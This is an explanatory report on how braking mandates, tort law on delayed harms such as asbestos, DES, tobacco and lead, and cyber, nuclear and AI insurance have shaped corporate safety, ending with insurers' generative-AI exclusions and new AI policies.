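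A partnership between manufacturers and NHTSA linked data on 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut rear-end crashes by 49 percent, WardsAuto reported. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that the reduction grew from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. Pedestrian AEB cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 percent. IIHS had earlier estimated a reduction of 25 to 27 percent for pedestrian crashes alone. The wider range of crashes in the newer study may explain part of the difference.

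### The 2024 rule

The commitment's tests went no faster than 25 mph, although the great majority of deaths happen at higher speeds, and it required no protection for pedestrians. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make AEB mandatory, and the agency issued the rule in May 2024. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and must avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

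NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles. It put the cost at about $354 million a year, mostly for better software. This time it assumed, in calculating the cost, that every new vehicle already had AEB, so the rule's value lay in making the systems work better. If ratings would have produced some of that improvement by 2029, the rule's contribution is smaller.

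Ratings may do less for pedestrians, who account for 238 of the 362 lives. They have no say in which car a driver buys, and NHTSA was unsure that buyers would favor a feature that protects other people. Most new cars already had some form of pedestrian braking before the rule, but 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when the systems are worse at detecting people.

NHTSA called the rule technology-forcing, meaning it required more than most cars could yet do. The agency had found one 2023 model, priced below the market average, that it judged able to meet the requirements. The manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, replied that even this car had failed to avoid contact in at least one run of the hardest test. NHTSA rejected most of the industry's objections in November 2024, and the group sued in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris,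 Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The dispute fits Mashaw and Harfst's account, in which manufacturers accept rules that follow their existing plans and fight rules that go further.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency wants to give manufacturers time to make the systems reliable, and it asked for evidence on cars that brake when there is no danger.

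Safety campaigners objected the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group, whose members include insurers, pointed out that manufacturers had already been given more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase also found it confounding that the same department was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

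The 90 percent figure includes systems that meet only the modest 2016 standard, so it does not resolve NHTSA's concern. But the performance of 2025 models is also a poor guide to what manufacturers could sell in 2029, especially given how quickly systems improved between 2023 and 2024. If NHTSA's 2024 estimate is right and no manufacturer complies early, building cars to the old standard for two more years would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The actual number would probably be lower, since manufacturers redesign their models at different times and many would meet the standard before 2031.

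## The legal record on harms that were delayed, spread out or hard to trace

Investigators can usually establish the cause of a road death, but a cancer that appears decades after exposure to a chemical is much harder to trace. American courts have handled large numbers of such cases since the 1970s.

### The "more likely than not" test

Someone who blames a chemical for a disease usually has to show both that the chemical can cause the disease (general causation) and that it caused this person's case (specific causation). General causation is not in doubt when a car crash breaks a passenger's arm, but with a chemical it often has to be proved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* explains that studies comparing exposed and unexposed groups can establish general causation but cannot identify which patients the chemical harmed. Courts therefore often use the group's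 figures to estimate the probability that the chemical caused one patient's disease, and ask whether it exceeds 50 percent.

Suppose 100 people in a region would get a certain cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions raise the number to 150. Each patient has a 33 percent chance of being one of the 50 whom the factory harmed, so none of them recovers damages. If the emissions had raised the number to 300, each patient's chance would be 67 percent. All 300 could then recover damages, although the factory harmed only 200 of them.

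The table assumes that each case is a $1 million loss and that every patient sues.

| Cases without and with the emissions | Cases the factory caused | Each patient's probability | Factory pays under the 50 percent test | Factory pays in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | 50 | 33% | Nothing | $50m |
| 100 and 190 | 90 | 47% | Nothing | $90m |
| 100 and 300 | 200 | 67% | $300m | $200m |

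Under proportional liability, each of the 150 patients in the first row would receive a third of $1 million, and the total would equal the harm the factory did. This also corrects the factory's incentives. Under the 50 percent test, a filter that cut the extra cases from 50 to 25 would prevent $25 million of harm but save the factory nothing. A filter that cut total cases from 300 to 190 would prevent $110 million of harm but save the factory $300 million, because every patient's claim would then fail. Under proportional liability, the factory's saving would equal the harm prevented in both cases. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, credits Shavell with the general version of this argument.

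If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, there is a 50 percent probability that it caused an exposed patient's illness. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes rulings from the 1980s in which judges applied this rule to claims that a swine flu vaccine had caused a nerve disorder. The American Law Institute accepts that a doubled risk can be enough evidence for a jury, but opposes requiring it, because a patient may be able to rule out other causes. For example, if a factory adds 50 cases of a disease to 100 that would have happened anyway, a patient has a 33 percent chance of being a victim of the factory. If smoking explains 60 of those 100 cases, a nonsmoker's chance is 56 percent (50 out of 90). The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have also pointed out that the usual calculation can underestimate the probability,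 because it misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so years earlier because of the exposure.

The legal scholar David Kaye defends the 50 percent test. In an example Ben-Shahar takes from him, a defendant has a 40 percent chance of having caused a $100 loss. If the court awards nothing, its expected error is $40. If it awards $40, the expected error is $48, because the award is certain to be either too low or too high. Kaye's argument is about accuracy in a single case, whereas Shavell's is about preventing harm across many cases. A more practical objection to proportional awards is the cost of litigation. If emissions raised cases of a disease from 100 to 102, all 102 patients could sue for about 2 percent of their losses, and legal fees could easily exceed the awards.

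Courts have rarely adopted proportional liability for disease, but some employers have. In 1982 British Nuclear Fuels and its unions set up a compensation scheme for workers with cancer. It pays a quarter of full compensation when the probability that radiation caused the disease reaches 20 percent, rising in steps to the full amount at 50 percent. In 2006 Britain's highest court ruled that when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos, each was liable only for its own share of the risk. Within three months Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, because workers would have lost part of their compensation if one of those employers had gone out of business.

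### Four products and the time they took to change

| Product | First strong evidence of harm | Effective change | Main channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1924 to the mid-1930s | Use down about 90 percent by the late 1980s | Liability and workplace mandates | Substitutes replaced most uses, and many victims received money |
| DES, a pregnancy drug | 1971 | 1971 | Mandate | Use in pregnancy ended, and some victims later received money |
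| Cigarettes | 1950 | Gradual from 1964, with a settlement in 1998 | Public information, taxes and state lawsuits | Fewer people smoke, but cigarettes are no safer |
| Leaded gasoline | 1924 for workers, 1960s and 1970s for the public | 1986 | Mandate | Lead nearly eliminated, and almost nobody compensated |

The dates are approximate, since scientists rarely agree on when evidence became strong.

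### Asbestos

Asbestos resists fire, and builders and shipyards used it widely as insulation. Inhaled fibers stay in the lungs and cause scarring called asbestosis, which usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, the appeals judge Wisdom (1973) traced the evidence of this danger from an English case in 1924 to general acceptance by the mid-1930s. The delay also misled researchers. In 1945 they surveyed insulation workers in American naval shipyards, found only three cases and called the work relatively safe, but 95 percent of the men had done it for less than ten years. In 1965 a study of 1,522 union insulators found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in more than 90 percent of those with over forty years' experience.

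Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him but thought it dissolved in the lungs. No manufacturer had warned insulators or tested how its products affected them. Borel sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. In practice, no one could tell whose dust had made him ill, but the jury found the six remaining defendants liable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The damages came to $79,436, including what four other companies had already paid to settle.

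*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) reported that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and that businesses and insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went mostly to lawyers on both sides. Carroll and colleagues counted at least 73 bankruptcies by mid-2004, and the economist Michelle White counted 85. Trusts set up in these bankruptcies still pay claims, but only a fraction of their agreed value.

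Asbestos litigation became a poor deterrent as it spread. When lawyers ran out of solvent manufacturers, they sued companies that had merely had asbestos on their premises. Carroll and colleagues argue that executives who see little connection between their conduct and their liability have no reason to change their conduct. The early suits had a clearer target, but most of the men suing had inhaled the dust decades before, so the companies could no longer protect them and could only stop exposing others.

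Those companies did largely stop. According to *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), American consumption fell from a record 803,000 tons in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, to 50 tons in 2025, as health and liability concerns led companies to switch to other materials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not try to ban most asbestos products until 1989, when use had already fallen by about 90 percent, so a general ban cannot explain the decline. But federal workplace limits on asbestos dust began in 1971, and the EPA restricted sprayed asbestos in 1973. Fear of lawsuits probably accounts for much of the decline, though nobody has separated its effect from that of these narrower rules.

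A federal appeals court struck down most of the 1989 asbestos ban in 1991. In 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use, with some deadlines as late as 2037. Chemical industry associations challenged the new ban as too strict, while a union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them, so it never considered whether the ban was justified (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), the 2024 rule is the first asbestos ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

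When harm takes years to appear, courts may also have to decide whether a company should pay for a danger that nobody could have known about when it sold the product. California's Supreme Court decided in an asbestos case that it need not, at least when the claim is about a missing warning (Los Angeles Times, 1991). This seems fair to manufacturers, but it gives them less reason to investigate risks that nobody else is studying. The *Borel* court had tried to limit that problem by holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and requiring them to test their products.

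### DES and market-share liability

DES, short for diethylstilbestrol, is a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving it for this purpose in 1947 and soon let any company sell it without a new application. A trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it. In April 1971 Boston doctors linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it. That November the FDA told manufacturers to stop selling it for use in pregnancy.

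The cancer caused by DES was so rare in young women that researchers could identify the cause from a handful of cases. But the daughters of women who had taken the drug during pregnancy had trouble proving which company had made it. About 200 companies had sold DES, all with the same formula, and pharmacists had dispensed whichever brand they had. By the time a daughter became ill, the records had often disappeared.

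In 1980, the California Supreme Court let a woman sue drug companies even though she could not tell which one had made the drug her mother took (*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*; Mosk, 1980). In an earlier case, two hunters had fired toward a third and nobody could tell whose shot hit him, so the court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. Applying that rule in *Sindell* would have been unfair, because she was suing only five of the 200 companies that might have made the drug. The court instead made each company pay according to its share of sales, provided that the companies she sued together held a substantial share of the market.

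If 1,000 daughters each suffered a $1 million loss, a company with 10 percent of sales would pay each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total. That is roughly the combined loss of the 100 daughters whose mothers took its pills. Under the 50 percent test, neither it nor any other company with less than half the market would have paid anything.

The dissenting judge, Frank Richardson, objected that a company would have to pay a woman it had very probably never harmed. He also thought the rule would favor women who couldn't identify the manufacturer, since they could choose among several wealthy defendants, while a woman who could identify it might find it bankrupt. The first objection still holds in any single case, but over many cases a company's payments under market-share liability should roughly match the harm it did. California partly answered the second in 1988 by limiting each company's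 liability to its own share of the market. If the companies in court had sold 70 percent of the drug, a victim would recover only 70 percent of her loss.

Other states tried variations. Wisconsin let juries assess how much risk each company had created, and Washington presumed equal shares until a company proved that its own was smaller. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used national market shares. Chief Judge Wachtler noted that California's litigants had spent years trying to establish local shares before settling on national ones. The court also did not let a company escape liability by proving that it had not made the pill in question, though one judge dissented from that part of the decision. Missouri and Iowa refused to create any such remedy.

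New York's deadline for suing used to run from the date of exposure, so many daughters of women who took DES had lost their claims before they knew they were ill. In 1986 the legislature changed the deadline to run from the date the victim discovered the injury, and gave DES victims whose time had run out one more year to sue.

Market-share liability cannot have removed DES from pregnancy care, because the FDA had acted nine years before *Sindell*. The rule might deter makers of later products, but less than one would expect from the arithmetic above. If a company with 10 percent of the market spends money to prevent $10 million of harm from its own pills, its liability falls by only $1 million, and its competitors get the rest of the benefit. Ben-Shahar attributes this objection to the economist Anthony Marino. The rule also suits only products that are equally dangerous whoever makes them.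 Most courts have refused to apply it to asbestos, because different products release different amounts of dust.

### Tobacco

In 1950 separate studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers than other patients were. Smokers began suing in 1954, and over the next four decades they and their families filed hundreds of suits without collecting any damages.

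Heavy smokers have at least ten times a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer, which implies a probability of 90 percent or more that smoking caused the disease, well above the 50 percent test. The plaintiffs' main obstacles were that the companies disputed the science, spent far more than the plaintiffs could afford, and persuaded juries that smokers had chosen the risk. The warning labels that Congress required from 1966 strengthened that last defense. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court also held that federal labeling law preempted some claims about inadequate warnings, though not claims of fraud. Cipollone's family had won $400,000 in 1988, lost it on appeal, and eventually dropped the case.

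The cigarette companies' legal position changed when their internal documents became public. In 1994 a paralegal's copies of papers from Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette maker, reached Congress and the press. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A suit by Minnesota later forced the companies to hand over millions of pages.

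Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and most other states followed. The companies could not easily blame a state, since it had not chosen to smoke. A state also did not have to prove what had caused any particular smoker's illness if it could show how much smoking had added to its total medical costs. Florida changed its law in 1994 to let the state use this kind of statistical proof and market-share liability. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 reached an agreement for the companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also stopped advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, and closed their main lobbying group.

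Before the settlement, adult smoking had already fallen from 42 percent in 1965 to about 24 percent in 1998, mostly because of public information, taxes and restrictions on smoking. The settlement led the largest companies to raise prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, which worked much like a tax. Smoking among high school students fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, although several states also raised cigarette taxes in those years.

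Cigarettes did not become safer. In 2014 the Surgeon General concluded that smokers at that time had a higher risk of lung cancer than smokers in 1964, despite smoking fewer cigarettes, probably because cigarette design had changed. The settlement did not compensate individual smokers. States spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking, and the annual payments gave them a financial interest in continued cigarette sales. Supporters can fairly reply that the suits exposed the documents and ended some advertising to children after Congress had failed to pass a broader settlement. Congress did not give the FDA power over how companies make cigarettes until 2009.

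### Leaded gasoline

In 1923 American companies began adding a lead compound to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Manufacturers suspended sales, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and in the 1970s researchers linked lead levels then common in children to lower intelligence.

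A child who had lost three IQ points to lead would have had almost no chance of winning a lawsuit. The loss is within the normal error of an IQ test, and the lead could have come from paint, water pipes, food cans or passing cars, yet the total harm across millions of children was enormous. Consumer pressure did not help either. Unleaded gasoline cost a few cents more, and in the early 1980s the EPA found drivers illegally putting leaded fuel in more than a tenth of the cars designed for unleaded.

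The EPA required large gas stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974 because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollution. It issued a separate rule in 1973 to cut the lead in gasoline for health reasons. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The judges allowed the agency to act on a significant risk to public health without proving that lead from gasoline had harmed any particular person. When harm is diffuse, that standard is much easier to meet than the one a plaintiff faces.

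By 1986 the EPA had cut the limit for leaded gasoline to 0.1 grams a gallon, compared with an average of more than two grams in the early 1970s. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 percent between surveys in 1976–1980 and 1988–1991. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans, but blood lead had closely followed gasoline sales. This is the clearest case in this section of a mandate reducing a diffuse harm, though it came about 50 years after the first deaths and was partly meant to protect catalytic converters.

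### Suing on behalf of many people

Class actions can make small claims worth bringing, but courts often find that claims about disease differ too much to combine. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a nationwide class of nicotine-dependent smokers, partly because state laws differed and each smoker had relied on different information. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class settlement meant to resolve future asbestos claims. Class members who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who might fall ill later needed the money to last, and many could not know that they belonged to the class.

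A government can avoid some of these problems by suing for public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air or public health. It can ask for money to clean up the hazard without proving what happened to each victim. Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2019 three of them agreed to pay $305 million. But Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar suit in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Critics argue that these suits let judges make policy and avoid the limits of product liability law. Supporters answer that only governments can sue effectively for harm to a whole community. Results vary so much between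 states that a company can hardly predict what it will owe.

### Paying before illness or without a lawsuit

Medical monitoring awards cover tests for people who have been exposed to a hazard but are not yet ill. They make a company pay sooner, when it is more likely to be solvent and discounts the cost less. New Jersey's highest court allowed such an award in 1987 to residents whose well water a landfill had contaminated. New York's highest court refused in 2013 to create a separate claim for healthy smokers who wanted lung scans. Courts that refuse these awards often worry that millions of healthy people could sue and use up money that sick people will need.

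One settlement combined monitoring with research. Residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia had sued because their drinking water contained PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. In 2004 DuPont agreed to pay for an independent panel of epidemiologists, and about 69,000 people gave medical information and blood samples. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, and the settlement barred DuPont from disputing that PFOA could cause those diseases in the residents. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 suits for $671 million. The approach produced evidence that no single plaintiff could have afforded to gather, but it took more than a decade and needed a company that could pay.

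Some scholars would let people collect damages for the risk itself, before any illness appears. Someone with a 1 percent chance of an illness that would justify $1 million in damages would receive $10,000 immediately. Ben-Shahar notes that this could give companies better incentives than lawsuits filed after people fall ill, but most recipients would never fall ill, and those who did would receive far too little. The claims would also be small and numerous, so many people might still not sue.

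A no-fault compensation fund pays people who meet set criteria, whether or not anyone was careless. Since 1988 an American fund has paid for certain vaccine injuries, using a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. Such a fund can cost less to run than lawsuits, but a flat tax gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines. Funds also need a reliable forecast of future claims, which is hard to make for diseases that develop slowly. Congress considered a national asbestos fund of about $140 billion in 2005 and 2006, but the proposal failed partly because of disagreement over whether that would be enough and how much each company should contribute.

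A 1973 Japanese law created a fund for people with asthma and certain other lung diseases who had lived long enough in a heavily polluted area. They could collect without proving what had made them ill. Factories paid most of the cost through a charge on each unit of sulfur oxides they emitted, so a factory that cut its emissions paid less. The fund inevitably paid some people whose asthma had other causes. As emissions fell, the charge per unit had to rise steeply to support patients already enrolled, and industry objected that it was paying for past pollution. Japan stopped admitting new patients to the fund in 1988.

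## Insurers' record on cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, and their response to AI

Courts usually deal with slow or diffuse harms long after companies could have prevented them. Insurers can act sooner because they decide every year whom to cover and on what terms. They have covered cyberattacks for more than 20 years and nuclear power for more than 60, using very different methods. Both records help explain how insurers are treating artificial intelligence.

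### Two decades of cyber insurance

A cyber policy pays for losses such as stolen data or a network locked by criminals. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal information. Victims then brought class actions, and insurers offered to cover the legal costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would require companies to secure their networks in return for cover, much as fire insurers had promoted sprinklers.

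In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers help companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but do little to prevent attacks. Daniel Schwarcz is the law professor who, with Kenneth Abraham, had already questioned regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

Cyber insurers' first obstacle was a lack of data. The law did not require companies to report most attacks, so companies kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that most early policies covered only data breaches because insurers had some figures on those. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old claims a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware, in which criminals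 lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge how well customers protected themselves. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) and still have old accounts without it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics maker, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, despite claiming wider use on its application. The company agreed to give up the policy, but this enforced the authentication condition only after the attack it was meant to prevent.

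Most insurers could not measure a company's security well, so they set premiums by its revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. In a 2019 study of policies filed with state regulators, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that some pricing formulas adjusted for security, though many still based the starting price on revenue or assets.

Insurers should eventually learn from their own claims which safeguards work. But they often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack, and the lawyer may not want to create evidence that victims could use in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and the security researcher Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to attacks, and reported in 2023 that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a formal report or recommend improvements. Interviews can establish that this happens,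 but not how often it leads to another attack. After a plane crash, by contrast, federal investigators publish the facts regardless of what the airline's lawyers want.

A cyberattack can hit many of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20. If every company depends on the same software, which has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the insurer will usually pay nothing but will occasionally owe $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the first is easy to insure. Cyber insurers have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some disasters, such as attacks by foreign governments.

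### Insurers and multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication is the best evidence against this bleak account. After the ransomware losses, many insurers refused to cover companies that lacked it. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making it standard. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the broader claim that insurers' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity.

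Neither offers adoption figures to support this. Insurers probably did speed up adoption, because a company that needed a policy had a deadline and could not easily argue. But some of the adoption would have happened anyway, as with stability control in cars. Since 2018, New York's financial regulator had required many of the companies it supervises to use multi-factor authentication. Large software companies were also promoting it, and ransomware gave every business a reason to want it.

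The requirement also didn't guarantee good protection. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims and found that multi-factor authentication made a difference mainly when companies used it for all remote logins, administrators' accounts and sensitive data. Marsh sells insurance and security advice, and companies that protect every account are probably careful in other ways too. Still, the study suggests that insurers can learn from questionnaires once they match them to enough claims.

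Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the government should have collected incident data itself. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, Congress ordered companies that run critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators also find it hard to know which safeguards to require. Their case for regulation is therefore strongest for mandatory reporting, which would also help insurers.

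### Nuclear insurance and the industry's own inspectors

In the 1950s American insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of liability cover for each nuclear plant. This was a very large policy for the time but far less than a severe accident might cost, and utilities would not build reactors on those terms. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of large reactors to buy the private cover, added up to $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total.

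Operators have since replaced the government's share with their own money. An insurance pool called American Nuclear Insurers now provides the first $500 million of coverage for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

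The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, but it gives a careless operator little extra reason to improve, because after an accident at its own plant it would owe the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Losing the plant is a bigger financial threat. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost about $1 billion to clean up, while insurers paid roughly $71 million in liability claims and legal costs.

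After that accident the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch how people work, and give the plant a confidential grade. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A cyber insurer that demands an intrusive inspection may lose the customer to a competitor. A mutual is less likely to lose customers this way, because they own it and would share the cost of one another's accidents.

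Safety improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules after 1979. Every American plant faced both the new rules and the new inspections, so researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing plants.

One case suggests that INPO's inspectors needed the regulator to force changes. INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. Both the NRC and INPO missed a football-sized hole that leaking acid had eaten in the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers at the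 plant discovered it in 2002.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents, few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Sometimes nobody can tell whether AI was involved, for example when a criminal has used it to write malicious software. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. They also accept that many AI failures are accidents, which are easier to predict than the moves of a determined attacker, but think AI changes too fast for this to help much.

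The scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, according to CSIS. They point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. Their argument is about whether companies will be able to buy cover, and Abraham has also argued that insurance can be widely available without making anyone safer.

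Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI" and worry that one fault could produce many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. The broadest, for general liability policies, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The third applies to policies covering products and finished work. ISO defines generative AI as a system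 trained on data that can create content or responses. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

Some insurers have written wider exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Berkley designed it for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, according to Claims Journal. CSIS objects that an accusation of AI use could be enough to remove cover, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a review by the law firm Fenwick, cover for directors and for employment claims is changing most, while cyber policies remain the steadiest source of cover for AI losses.

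### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions with state regulators by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes (2026) repeats the figure of 2,369 but presents it as a number of policies in the headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 filings, and it might then attach the form to thousands of policies or to none.

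*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes a filing as a tool that insurers keep ready in case they need it. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. An executive who had helped write the ISO forms told Claims Journal that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. A September market survey found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

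Reports also differ on how often states approve the exclusions. The news site The Information reported that states approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers, while a company that tracks filings put the figure at just over 41 percent by late April. That company counted less than 1 percent as refused, so many of the others were probably still waiting for a decision.

Predictions from companies with something to sell have been less reliable. A founder of Testudo, a start-up that covers generative AI, forecast that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Later evidence does not support a figure that high. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few AI claims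 (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

CSIS describes the exclusions as regulation by withdrawal. They could make some companies more careful, since a company without insurance bears its own losses, and could keep others from using AI at all. But a broad exclusion doesn't reward any particular safeguard, because a company that has an employee check every AI output loses the same cover as one that checks nothing. According to the filings tracker's forecast, some insurers will restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. That would give customers a direct reason to keep records and submit to audits.

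### Policies for companies that use AI

Several insurers now sell cover for AI losses, some by adding it to ordinary policies and others through separate ones. The table compares four companies that examine their customers in different ways. Munich Re is a large German reinsurer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Testudo and Harbor are start-ups.

| Company | Intended customers | How it assesses or controls the risk |
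|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies that depend on a particular AI model | Agrees on a target for accuracy or errors and pays if the model misses it |
| AIUC | Companies that supply or use AI agents | Requires certification against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Companies that use another company's generative AI | Asks about the model's supplier, its use and the business, without an invasive audit |
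| Harbor | Companies that run AI agents | Plans to monitor the agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk |

Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) of S&P Global that the company could quote a price within an hour. This resembles the quick assessments that limited cyber insurers' influence on security. However, Testudo asks which company supplied the AI model. If it charged more for models that caused more claims, customers would have a reason to prefer safer ones, and developers might notice that preference.

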